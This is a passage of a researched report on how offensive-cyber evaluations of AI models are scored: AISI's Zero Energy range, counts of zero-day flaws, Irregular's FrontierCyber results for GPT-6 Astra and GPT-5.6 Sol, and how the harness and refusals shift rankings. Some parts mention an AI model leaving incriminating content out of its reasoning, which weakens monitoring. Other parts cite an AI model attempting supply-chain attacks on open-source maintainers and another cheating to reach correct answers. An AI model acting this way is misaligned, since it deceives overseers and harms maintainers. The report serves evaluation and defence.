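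Other differences from a real company could have made the attack easier or harder. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services to manage their accounts, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on cloud systems. Zero Energy also has no forgotten old machines to exploit and no employees to deceive, so some real networks may be easier targets. AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could also have improved the results.

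The most serious problem was that the range's router was misconfigured. AISI had intended the models to break into machines on the outer edge of the network before they could reach the protected systems inside. The misconfiguration let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network and then reach the internal services directly, including the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts and permissions.

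This weakens the claim that the models can break into a hardened company network from outside, because they could skip the first stage of the attack. It also means the network had an accidental weakness in addition to any flaws in its intended design. The median times and costs are probably lower than the complete attack would have required.

The error does less to weaken the claim that the models can defeat strong internal defences. An attacker who can reach a domain controller doesn't yet control it, and the models still had to get past the hardened services. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router, as it probably did, its failures show that the mistake alone wasn't enough for a model to succeed. AISI's earlier ranges also assumed that the attacker already had access to the network, so the error made Zero Energy more like them. The comparison with The Last Ones is still good evidence that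 models have become better at attacking defended systems from the inside.

Finding and exploiting the error also took some skill, and real networks contain configuration mistakes too. But AISI wanted to know how models perform against a network without this weakness, which these runs can't show. The institute could find out by correcting the router and repeating the test. If the models still succeeded but took much longer, the added time would indicate how much work the mistake had saved.

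## How is the discovery of unknown flaws scored?

A model that finds a zero-day can't be repeating a published answer, so the discovery is unusually strong evidence of skill. Developers have begun to publish how many flaws their models have found, with totals in the thousands. But a total also depends on which software people chose to search, how long they searched, who helped the model, and luck. Nobody can rank two models by their totals unless all of these were the same for both.

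### Why a count misleads

When the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it also opened a public ledger of flaws its GLM models had found. The company claimed more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Four days later, the ledger listed 2,436 findings, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Only 53 were public, and the other 98% were still under embargo. The firm Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 findings, or 56%, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted 325 and 212. Each organisation presumably picked its own targets and had its own specialists working with the model. noze concludes that these numbers describe a disclosure programme, not a model. That seems right, since the ledger doesn't measure how many flaws GLM-5.3 would find alone,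 or whether it would find more than GLM-5.2 in the same software and time.

Anthropic keeps a more detailed ledger, which shows how much a total depends on what someone counts. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
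| Candidates those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total. Anthropic also prioritizes the most serious findings, so the same rate may not hold for the rest. "Real" includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although it lags because patches take a long time to write.

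The total also grows with effort. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the ledger's figure for 22 May of 1,596 flaws disclosed across 281 projects. By November, the total had more than tripled, across 680 projects. Better models may explain part of the increase, but Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck, so much of it could reflect how many reports people had time to process.

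Counting a model's raw output can overstate its discoveries even more. CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws from the University of California, Berkeley, also reports an open-ended search across 60 software projects. The search produced 759 crashes in programs that already had the relevant patch. Only 35 of those crashes still occurred in the latest versions, and manual review reduced them to nine distinct zero-days, or one for about every 84 original crashes.

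Even a confirmed zero-day may be of little use to an attacker. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the faulty code may not run in a normal installation, or an attacker may have no way to send it input. The flaw may also not combine with others into an attack that achieves anything. Searches for new flaws also normally record only successes, so a reader learns that a model found nine flaws but not how many it missed.

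### Recognising a flaw that nobody has listed

An evaluator could avoid open-ended searches by counting how many of a program's known vulnerabilities a model finds. *SWE-Test* (2026) argues that this count is biased because nobody can list every flaw in a real program. A model that finds ten real flaws, none of them on the evaluator's list, would score zero.

*SWE-Test* therefore gives the model a branch in a program's code and asks for an input that makes the program take it. A computer can check the answer without a list of flaws, and the inputs sometimes trigger real bugs. The task covers much of the work of finding a vulnerability, such as reading code and working out what input it accepts. But it doesn't test whether the model can decide where to look, because the evaluator chooses the branch.

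Another method is to check whether the model has broken a security rule, whatever flaw it used. *MobileCybench* (Ho, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) contains 495 such checks, called probes, for 13 Android apps. A probe might test whether one user can read another's private data. Because it describes the rule and not a particular flaw, it can detect a vulnerability that its author didn't know about. Ho and colleagues tested five coding agents, which acted either as a malicious app on the victim's phone or as a remote attacker with a basic account. The agents triggered 28.8% of the probes without access to the apps' source code and only slightly more, 32.8%, with it. Building and running the benchmark also uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, most of which the apps' maintainers have confirmed. The method can still miss a serious flaw that breaks a rule nobody thought to write down.

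Tests of known vulnerabilities sometimes uncover new ones by accident. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), the model looks for a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and submits an input that triggers it. The grader runs the input on the vulnerable version, a version with that flaw fixed and the latest version. If the latest version also crashes, the model may have found a different flaw. This check turned up two zero-days in V8, Chrome's engine, and one flaw in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's engine, that had already been reported. Chrome's reward programme paid $20,000 for one of the V8 flaws. Automatic grading can establish that a flaw is still unfixed, but not that nobody has reported it.

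Someone has to search vulnerability records to tell whether a reported flaw is new. In the web tests of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents reported valid flaws that weren't on the benchmark's list. Some were public vulnerabilities that its designers had left out, and others were zero-days. The designers checked the apparent zero-days by hand to rule out duplicates and confirm that an attacker could exploit them.

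These by-products are good evidence that a model can discover new flaws, but they don't give a success rate because nobody set a fixed number of opportunities to find a flaw.

### How FrontierCyber fixes everything except the route

Irregular designed FrontierCyber, which it released in late June 2026, to provide that fixed number of opportunities. Each challenge has three parts:

- **Environment:** the real system that the model attacks, such as a phone, a router, a database or a browser.
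- **Objective:** what the model has to achieve, such as reading a protected file or running its own code on a server.
- **Configuration:** the model's starting position, including its access, tools, information and budget of time or tokens.

All three are the same for every model. The model has to find its own route, because Irregular plants no vulnerability and gives no hint about where to look. In one challenge, the model controls an ordinary app without special permissions on a physical phone and has to obtain a file from the phone's Downloads folder. In another, it has to build a web page that runs the model's code when a browser opens the page.

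To prove it has succeeded, the model has to recover a hidden flag, which might be in a file, a database or a program's memory. Irregular can therefore check the result objectively without knowing the solution in advance.

Repeating the same attack on real equipment takes a lot of preparation. Irregular keeps racks of devices and resets them between runs, because a difference as small as one extra app on a phone may create or remove a route of attack. Irregular also leaves the target's normal defences in place when the test environment supports them.

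A serious disadvantage of the open route is that, like AISI's Zero Energy range, it has no reference solution, so a challenge that every model fails may be impossible. A success rate of 38% therefore doesn't mean that the model found 38% of the flaws that could be found.

### Predicting difficulty before anyone knows the answer

Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Since SOLVE works only when the scorer knows the solution, FrontierCyber's scorers use evidence that is available before the first run:

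- the programming language, how readable and exposed the code is, and how complex the system is
- how closely experts have already examined the system, and how often they have found flaws in it
- the model's starting privileges and the interfaces it can use
- how many steps the attack will probably need, and how strong the system's protections are

For a phone or another device, the scorer starts with the difficulty of the most similar piece of software, such as the browser if the attack begins with a web link. The scorer then multiplies that difficulty by separate factors for the point of entry, the objective and the state of the device.

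These inputs are sensible, but most describe the search rather than the flaw, so scorers could overrate a challenge that depends on a simple mistake in heavily examined software. Irregular gives no formula or weights in its June description, so outsiders can't recalculate a score or test which inputs predict difficulty best.

Difficulty can also change while the challenge stays the same. Once researchers publish a new technique, an attack that needed exceptional skill may become routine. Irregular's scores therefore apply only at the time of the evaluation. Irregular compares models only if they are tested at the same time and on the same snapshot (a dated, fixed version of the suite).

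After the runs, Irregular compares its predictions with the models' results. This should improve later estimates, but it could become circular. If Irregular moved every challenge that models solved easily into the Easy band, the bands would match those models' results by construction, so the original predictions are a fairer test of the method.

### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and reaching the objective

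A model can make progress on a FrontierCyber challenge and still not get the flag. Suppose it has to read a private file through a browser. It finds a flaw that corrupts the browser's memory, then writes an exploit to run its own code inside the browser. But the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the machine, still blocks access to the file.

Irregular counts only the complete attack as a solve. It separately credits partial progress, such as identifying a promising part of the system, finding a real vulnerability, building part of an exploit or combining several steps.

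To detect such progress, Irregular places markers in the environment, such as unique strings, files and database entries. On one phone, it installed an app with a distinctive name. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone. If the name appears in the model's reasoning while the model is working through the browser, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, which points to an unknown vulnerability.

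This kind of marker works only if the model writes the name somewhere the evaluator can read it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Irregular might therefore miss more of Astra's partial successes, although the count of complete solves wouldn't change.

A program checks the flag and any markers it can verify. Experts read the run when the evidence needs interpretation, for example to decide whether an unexpected crash is a real vulnerability. An AI scoring agent can help them, using criteria based on a sample of runs that experts have graded. It can't award a solve by itself, because a solve needs proof from the environment. The agent's mistakes would therefore mainly affect partial credit, which is only as reliable as the agent's agreement with the experts.

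Other tests treat partial progress differently. ExploitBench, which starts from known flaws in V8, divides each exploit into 16 milestones and gives a model credit for those it reaches, with full marks for running arbitrary code. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known vulnerabilities, gives no credit for an incomplete exploit, and a judge must confirm that the model used the intended flaw.

In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different published one in the same engine and used that to run its own code. ExploitBench gives full credit for this, but ExploitGym's judge would reject it. According to noze, only 36.4% to 83.1% of the milestones reached in ExploitBench's original tests, depending on the model, involved the intended flaw.

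FrontierCyber avoids this dispute because no flaw is the intended one. But a flag alone doesn't show how the model got it, so someone has to study the run to learn whether the model discovered a flaw, adapted a published one or exploited a mistake in the set-up.

### The September 2026 results

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of 226 challenges. The rates in the table come from Irregular, and the number of Elite challenges comes from OpenAI.

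| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved at least 52 challenges that Sol didn't, and it did better in every band except Elite. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to luck. Irregular also estimated that, across all three of its test suites, a successful attack with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

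Both models had to be tested on the same snapshot because a model's score can differ between snapshots, as Sol's did. Irregular found that Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, on the snapshot used for its June report.

The Elite result is much less informative than the others. If a model solves none of the seven challenges, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on challenges of this kind runs from 0% to 41%. The challenges also have no reference solution, so we don't know whether any of them can be solved.

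### Do the difficulty bands work?

If the bands measured difficulty well, success rates should fall from Easy to Medium to Hard. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the others, as expected, but it solved a larger share of Hard challenges than of Medium ones. Sol's success rate rose slightly with each step from Easy to Hard, so the bands predicted almost nothing about its performance.

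Chance could explain the reversal. If each rate is the share of challenges solved, the published totals fit a suite of 43 Easy, 107 Medium and 69 Hard challenges, although other divisions also fit. With that split, Astra solved 32 of the 107 Medium challenges and 27 of the 69 Hard ones. If the two bands were equally difficult, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four or five. Sol also scored higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, but by only two percentage points.

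The predictions may also be wrong, because FrontierCyber's inputs draw largely on human experience of security research, and evaluators have found that the kinds of problem that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for models. For example, past scrutiny might make a flaw harder for a person to find but matter less to a model that can read a whole codebase quickly.

Differences in the mix of challenges could produce the same pattern even if the difficulty of finding each flaw was judged correctly. The Medium band might contain more systems with no usable flaw, or more physical devices that are awkward for a model to operate. The Hard band might contain more known vulnerabilities, which a model could partly remember. Irregular also sets different objectives on the same kinds of system, so a model might use one flaw to solve several challenges, which would raise the rate for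 a whole band.

The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations. Results for each challenge would help, especially if they showed which challenges shared a system or involved a known flaw. Repeating the test with several unrelated models would show whether the reversal persists, though models from different companies could still share the same strengths.

Irregular warns that a single prediction may be inaccurate and that readers should look at results across the suite. Looking at the whole suite helps when some predictions are too high and others too low. It doesn't help if scorers consistently overestimate one type of challenge, because adding more challenges of that type would repeat the mistake.

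The uncertainty matters most for claims about the level a model has reached. Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty it can reach, but it would be strange to call Sol a Hard-level attacker when it failed 86% of the Easy challenges. The comparison between the two models is much more reliable because both attempted the same challenges, so Astra's higher rate within each band doesn't depend on whether the band's difficulty label is right.

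### Why 86 solves are not 86 zero-days

Some FrontierCyber challenges use older software versions with publicly known flaws. The model still has to find a route and build a working exploit, but it doesn't have to discover a new flaw. Irregular labels these challenges separately because they measure a different ability. Its September report says that Astra found and exploited "multiple" zero-days that Sol didn't identify, but gives no total.

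Even if every challenge used up-to-date software, the number of zero-days found could differ from the number of challenges solved. A model might solve several challenges with the same zero-day, or need more than one zero-day for a single challenge. It can also find a zero-day but fail to reach the objective, which earns only partial credit.

A case from the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol falls between the categories. The model had to run code outside a sandboxed environment. It read the history of the environment's source code and noticed a bug fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. It suspected that the fix addressed a security flaw still present in the installed version, and built a working exploit. The model recovered the flag five hours after the merge. The developers released a version containing the fix four days later.

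Irregular calls this an "ε-day", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. The developers had already fixed the bug, so it wasn't strictly a zero-day. But they hadn't yet released a version with the fix, and an attacker with the same exploit could have reached every user. A simple count of zero-days would leave out this result, despite its practical importance.

Counts can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, also identified the most severe vulnerabilities that Sol found in June, so a list of Sol's discoveries wouldn't have shown progress from one model to the next. With a fixed set of challenges, the evaluator can test both models on the same tasks and compare the results.

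### What the published cases show

Irregular has described a few of the discoveries in general terms. In September, it reported three by Astra.

The first was a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database. Astra wrote an exploit that ran its own code with the database server's privileges, which would let an attacker read the server's data. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the latest release at the time. This is strong evidence of practical ability because the target was current software and the exploit gave the attacker real control.

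Astra also found a new memory flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code inside the affected process. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for this challenge. With ordinary settings, an attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox, so the result does not show that Astra could take over a user's computer through the browser.

On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. It studied the relevant parts of the phone's software and practised on its own test data before altering the target message. The potential damage is more limited than in the database case because an attacker would first need an app with access to the victim's messages.

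In June, Sol also found a database flaw that let someone with a restricted, read-only account run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Sol also found a flaw in several current phone models from a major manufacturer that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files.

Evaluators choose which cases to publish, so these are probably among the most striking successes. They show what a solve can mean, but not how serious a typical one is.

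Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts got a different result with Astra in September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The browser test had a problem similar to Irregular's. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The second success is better evidence than the first. Evaluators who find that a target was weakened can do the same by restoring the protections and repeating the test.

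The two organisations' results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI gave Astra web access, the target's source code and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it on different targets without public internet access. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, rightly warns against treating the two sets of tests as one evaluation. OpenAI's experts show what Astra could do on a couple of difficult targets with generous resources. FrontierCyber gives a better idea of how often it succeeds across many systems.

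OpenAI's earlier tests add to the evidence of a change between models. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol couldn't produce a working exploit of critical severity against any program in a set of widely used, hardened software in standard configurations. The model also had a large amount of computing power in that test. But the targets and set-up may have differed from those in September, so the contrast is weaker evidence than FrontierCyber's direct comparison.

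### How disclosure delays outside checking

Evaluators normally report a new flaw privately to the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing the details. This practice, known as responsible or coordinated disclosure, protects users, but it also means outsiders can't yet check most of the discoveries behind the newest results. They can't confirm that a flaw was new, judge its severity or see whether several solves relied on the same flaw.

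Irregular said in September that it was still disclosing Astra's zero-days, and it withheld technical details because some of the flaws might remain in use. It had earlier found three zero-days in the open-source projects Soft Serve and QuickJS while expanding its test suite in 2025. The projects have since patched them, so outside researchers can examine the flaws and the fixes.

Outsiders can wait a long time for findings to be published. Many organisations use a 90-day limit, but a deadline doesn't guarantee publication. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic opened its ledger, the security firm VulnCheck could see only 27 fixed flaws there. Ten other findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and were still secret. By November, Anthropic had published many more. OpenAI, which describes its policy as friendly to developers, sets no fixed deadline by default, so outsiders can't predict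 when they will be able to check its models' discoveries.

AI has also made the delays harder to avoid. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who handles vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, described their processes as "bursting at the seams". Each reported flaw takes time to reproduce and fix, even if a model found it in minutes. Evaluators who test models on real software therefore create work for its maintainers, and this work increases as the models improve.

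Some checking is possible before publication. The software's maker can confirm a flaw, as Chrome's reward programme did for the one in *SEC-bench Pro*. Anthropic also publishes a ledger containing a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short code calculated from its details. When it later releases those details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, and the date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records. Independent proof of when a hash appeared would require a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

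## How much do comparisons between models depend on the challenges and the set-up?

In September 2026, Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on three suites: its atomic challenges, the scenario benchmark CyScenarioBench, and FrontierCyber. On the first two, Astra led by 1 to 32 percentage points.

| Test | Sol's success rate | Astra's success rate | Gain in percentage points | Fall in the failure rate |
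|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% | 15 | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 | 2% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 | 44% |

A reader who saw only the evasion result would think the models were about equally capable, but on CyScenarioBench alone, Astra would seem more than twice as good.

### How ceilings and averages change the gap

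Sol already succeeded on 94% of its network attack runs, so Astra could gain at most six points there, and it gained all six. On the scenarios, Astra could gain up to 73 points. Astra eliminated the largest shares of Sol's failures on network attacks and vulnerabilities, and less than half as large a share on scenarios.

That doesn't prove the atomic gains were larger, because a perfect score only sets a minimum for the model's ability. Odds are a fairer measure than percentage points, since they can keep growing as the success rate approaches 100%. Going from 27% to 59% multiplies the odds of success by about four. Going from 94% to 99%, a gain of only five points, would multiply them by about six. Astra had no failures in two families, so nobody can calculate its odds there or tell whether it improved more on those challenges than on scenarios.

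An overall average would depend mostly on how many challenges of each kind the evaluator happened to include. If the three atomic families count equally, Astra scores about 7 points higher than Sol. The gap grows to 10.5 points if evasion is left out, and to 13.5 if all three families are kept and CyScenarioBench is added as a fourth part with equal weight.

Irregular's earlier results also make the smaller gaps look less reliable. In every family, Sol's score was four to six points lower in September than in Irregular's June report. Irregular doesn't explain the drop, and it may have repeated the runs, replaced some challenges or changed the harness. On network attacks, Sol fell from 98% to 94%, a drop almost as large as the gap between Sol and Astra. The older GPT-5.5 scored 100% on network attacks in June, so comparing it with Astra across the two reports would show no progress.

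Astra looks worse than its predecessors when we count the challenges each model solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had solved every atomic challenge by its release. Sol solved all 22 in June, while Astra solved 20. Astra succeeded on every run in the other two families, so both challenges it missed must be in evasion. A difference of two challenges on such a lenient measure is weak evidence that Astra lost any ability.

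### GLM-5.2 on short and long tasks

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 looks competitive on short tasks but clearly behind on long ones. Irregular judged it roughly as capable overall as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with comparable technical depth on atomic challenges but lower reliability. It solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, where the other three did better. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but then failed to complete the remaining steps. It also solved nothing on FrontierCyber. Irregular gives no success rates for GLM-5.2, so readers can't tell how close the match is.

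AISI and CAISI tested the same model and estimated how far it was behind the leading closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. They found the closed model that it matched and compared the two models' release dates.

| Test | Models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
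| CAISI's combined cyber score | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks, as expected given the tests used. CAISI combined results on exploit development and contest-style challenges with older results on Cybench and CVE-Bench. None of these tests requires a model to take over a network in dozens of dependent steps, so CAISI's estimate of four months is not evidence against AISI's estimate of seven.

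AISI considers its range result weaker than its narrow-task result because it has many narrow tasks and few ranges. But Irregular found the same pattern with different private challenges, which makes it much more credible that GLM-5.2 falls behind on long attacks. Even within one range, the comparison depends on which step is used. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, but AISI found that it had needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7.

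AISI's headline estimate is that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the leading models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The evidence that the gap is shrinking comes mainly from the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 was four months behind and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro was five. On ranges, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, which also fits the earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on ranges than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the leading models even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro must therefore be more than seven months behind on ranges, longer than AISI's headline estimate.

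When the leading models are improving quickly, a four-month lag can also mean a very large gap in skill. Claude Mythos Preview appeared only about two months before GLM-5.2, but in CAISI's tests it captured 57% of the available milestones on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

Estimates for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, vary just as much. The US government put it about four months behind the leading American systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The lag is six to seven months on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from cyber tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's ability to build complete exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic,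 the researchers' employer, had announced five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards made it dangerous, so it had a reason to emphasise the similarity.

Z.ai's own figures show how the choice of test can reverse a ranking. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists these results for GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5:

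| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed with a six-hour limit | 130 | 247 |

In CyberGym's standard test, a model only has to produce an input that triggers a known vulnerability, whereas the other two benchmarks require an exploit. GLM-5.3 leads very slightly on the easier task but trails by a wide margin on the harder ones, so a developer that published only the CyberGym score could truthfully claim first place.

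Small private tests can produce yet another ranking. dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit flaws that the blog's researchers had previously discovered. GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, although AISI and CAISI found that even GLM-5.1's successor only matched Opus 4.6. The scenarios may suit the GLM models, but with only ten of them, two or three results could also decide the order.

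### When the suite changes

A benchmark can keep its name while its contents change. Irregular has published CyScenarioBench results for three different numbers of scenarios within five months:

| Report | Model | Scenarios | Solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 7 | 28% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | Not given | 27% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 9 | 59% |
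| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 13 | 3 | Not given |

The safest comparison is between the two September averages, because Irregular reported them side by side, presumably for the same ten scenarios. Sol's 7 out of 11 and Astra's 9 out of 10 aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of scenarios. Sol's two averages are consistent with Irregular having removed one scenario that Sol had solved in between 28% and 49% of its runs. If so, Sol had solved 6 of the remaining ten. Irregular may instead have run Sol again, and then the number could be different.

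AsiaOne compares GLM-5.3's 3 out of 13 with Astra's 9 out of 10 but warns that the tests weren't identical. Astra would probably still score higher if both models took the same tests. If the 13 scenarios include all ten that Astra attempted, Astra would have solved at least 9 of the 13 even if it failed the other three. If the two sets have little in common, the conclusion that Astra is stronger depends on the sets being similarly difficult, which the published totals don't show. In either case, the exact size of the gap is unknown.

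The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is less certain. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios, which Irregular considered its best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none. But Irregular doesn't say how many scenarios GLM-5.2 attempted, or whether they included the three that GLM-5.3 completed. If Irregular added those three later, GLM-5.2 couldn't have solved them.

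AISI deals with this problem by keeping an old set of tasks. Its full narrow suite now has 96 tasks, but it compared open and closed models on 70 of them so that it could include older models. As a check, it also used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. That is good evidence that the four- and five-month lags don't depend on the selection of tasks or the token budget. The disadvantage is that a fixed set eventually becomes saturated.

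### How much the harness matters

Two models' scores on identical challenges may not be comparable, because the harness affects what each model can do. In the university contest described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 of the 17 challenges depending on its harness. That fourfold difference is larger than most of the differences between models in this section.

Irregular has used different harnesses for different models in a single comparison. For *Model Evaluation*, it ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with web search and up to 1,000 tool calls per run. It ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex in its own agent. GPT-5.3-Codex completed no scenarios, and Irregular concluded that it was about as capable as the two older models. But Irregular later said that GPT-5.2 did better on CyScenarioBench than GLM-5.2, which also completed none, so GPT-5.2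 had apparently achieved something that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't. GPT-5.3-Codex might have been worse at long attacks, or Codex CLI might have been less suited to them than Irregular's agent. Running all three models in both harnesses would have distinguished between these explanations.

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works on defence and national security, tried to remove the harness altogether. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 American and Chinese models on the firm's Cyber Weapon Index. Each model controlled an attacker's machine by issuing one command at a time, without extra software to help it plan or use tools. A model's index score is the average of two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled programs and one for how far it got in taking over a corporate network. Claude Mythos came first with 80, ahead of xAI's Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. Claude Sonnet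 5 came 15th with 13.

Booz Allen then gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack harness and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5 and says the harness closed a 67-point gap. That goes further than the evidence, because Booz Allen doesn't publish a score for Sonnet with the harness. Sonnet 5 had originally scored 0 for finding flaws and 27 for attacking the network. If the harness raised the second score to match Mythos's 86 but left the first at 0, Sonnet's index would be 43, which would move it up to fourth place but leave it 37 points behind Mythos.

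The firm also doesn't report how Mythos or the other models would do with the same harness. The experiment suggests that the original ranking could easily change, but it doesn't provide a new one. The models' scores might end up close together if the harness helps weaker models most, but Mythos might stay well ahead if it helps every model.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in its finding that inexpensive software can make ordinary models dangerous. According to The Next Web, it published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. The report also says that models of every type scored near the maximum on a planted vulnerability, which is hard to reconcile with the eight models that scored 0 for finding flaws.

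Booz Allen's ranking also differs from those of the government evaluators. It put GLM-5.2 one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, effectively a tie, but CAISI found Opus 4.8 clearly ahead on ExploitBench, with 38% against 21%. Booz Allen also gave GLM-5.2 a higher network attack score than Moonshot's Kimi K3, 47 against 38, but CAISI and AISI found Kimi K3 stronger on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the range once in ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps.

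The harness could explain these disagreements, but so could differences between the networks or the models' refusals. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 with its system-level safeguards switched off. In Booz Allen's tests, a general OpenAI model refused a task that a related cyber-tuned model carried out. A refusal lowers the score just as a lack of skill does, so a ranking can partly measure how often the models refused.

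Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that the right pairing of model and harness could change results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where each side attacks the other while defending its own machine. That figure may not hold elsewhere, because the complete agents competed on only two machines, both rated very easy, in 20-minute matches. Each agent also used its own harness, such as Claude Code for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini CLI for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the differences between agents reflect both the harness and the model. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, whose own model and harness were among the competitors.

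### Different scores on CyberGym

The security company NSFOCUS reported a CyberGym score of 95.0% for GLM-5.3, while Z.ai reported 84.5% for the same model. NSFOCUS also built a system called NSFOCUS AI around GLM-5.2, which solved 1,411 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, or 93.6%. That result can't be compared directly with one from Z.ai, because CAISI noted in July that Z.ai had published no cyber results of its own for GLM-5.2.

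NSFOCUS's system selects relevant guidance for the model from a library based on the work of the company's own attack specialists, keeps the model to a fixed sequence of stages, and checks that a proposed input triggers the right flaw before submitting it. If the check fails, the model has to try again, for up to four and a half hours per task. Many failures on CyberGym come from inputs that crash both the vulnerable program and the repaired one, and a check like this can catch some of them before they are submitted.

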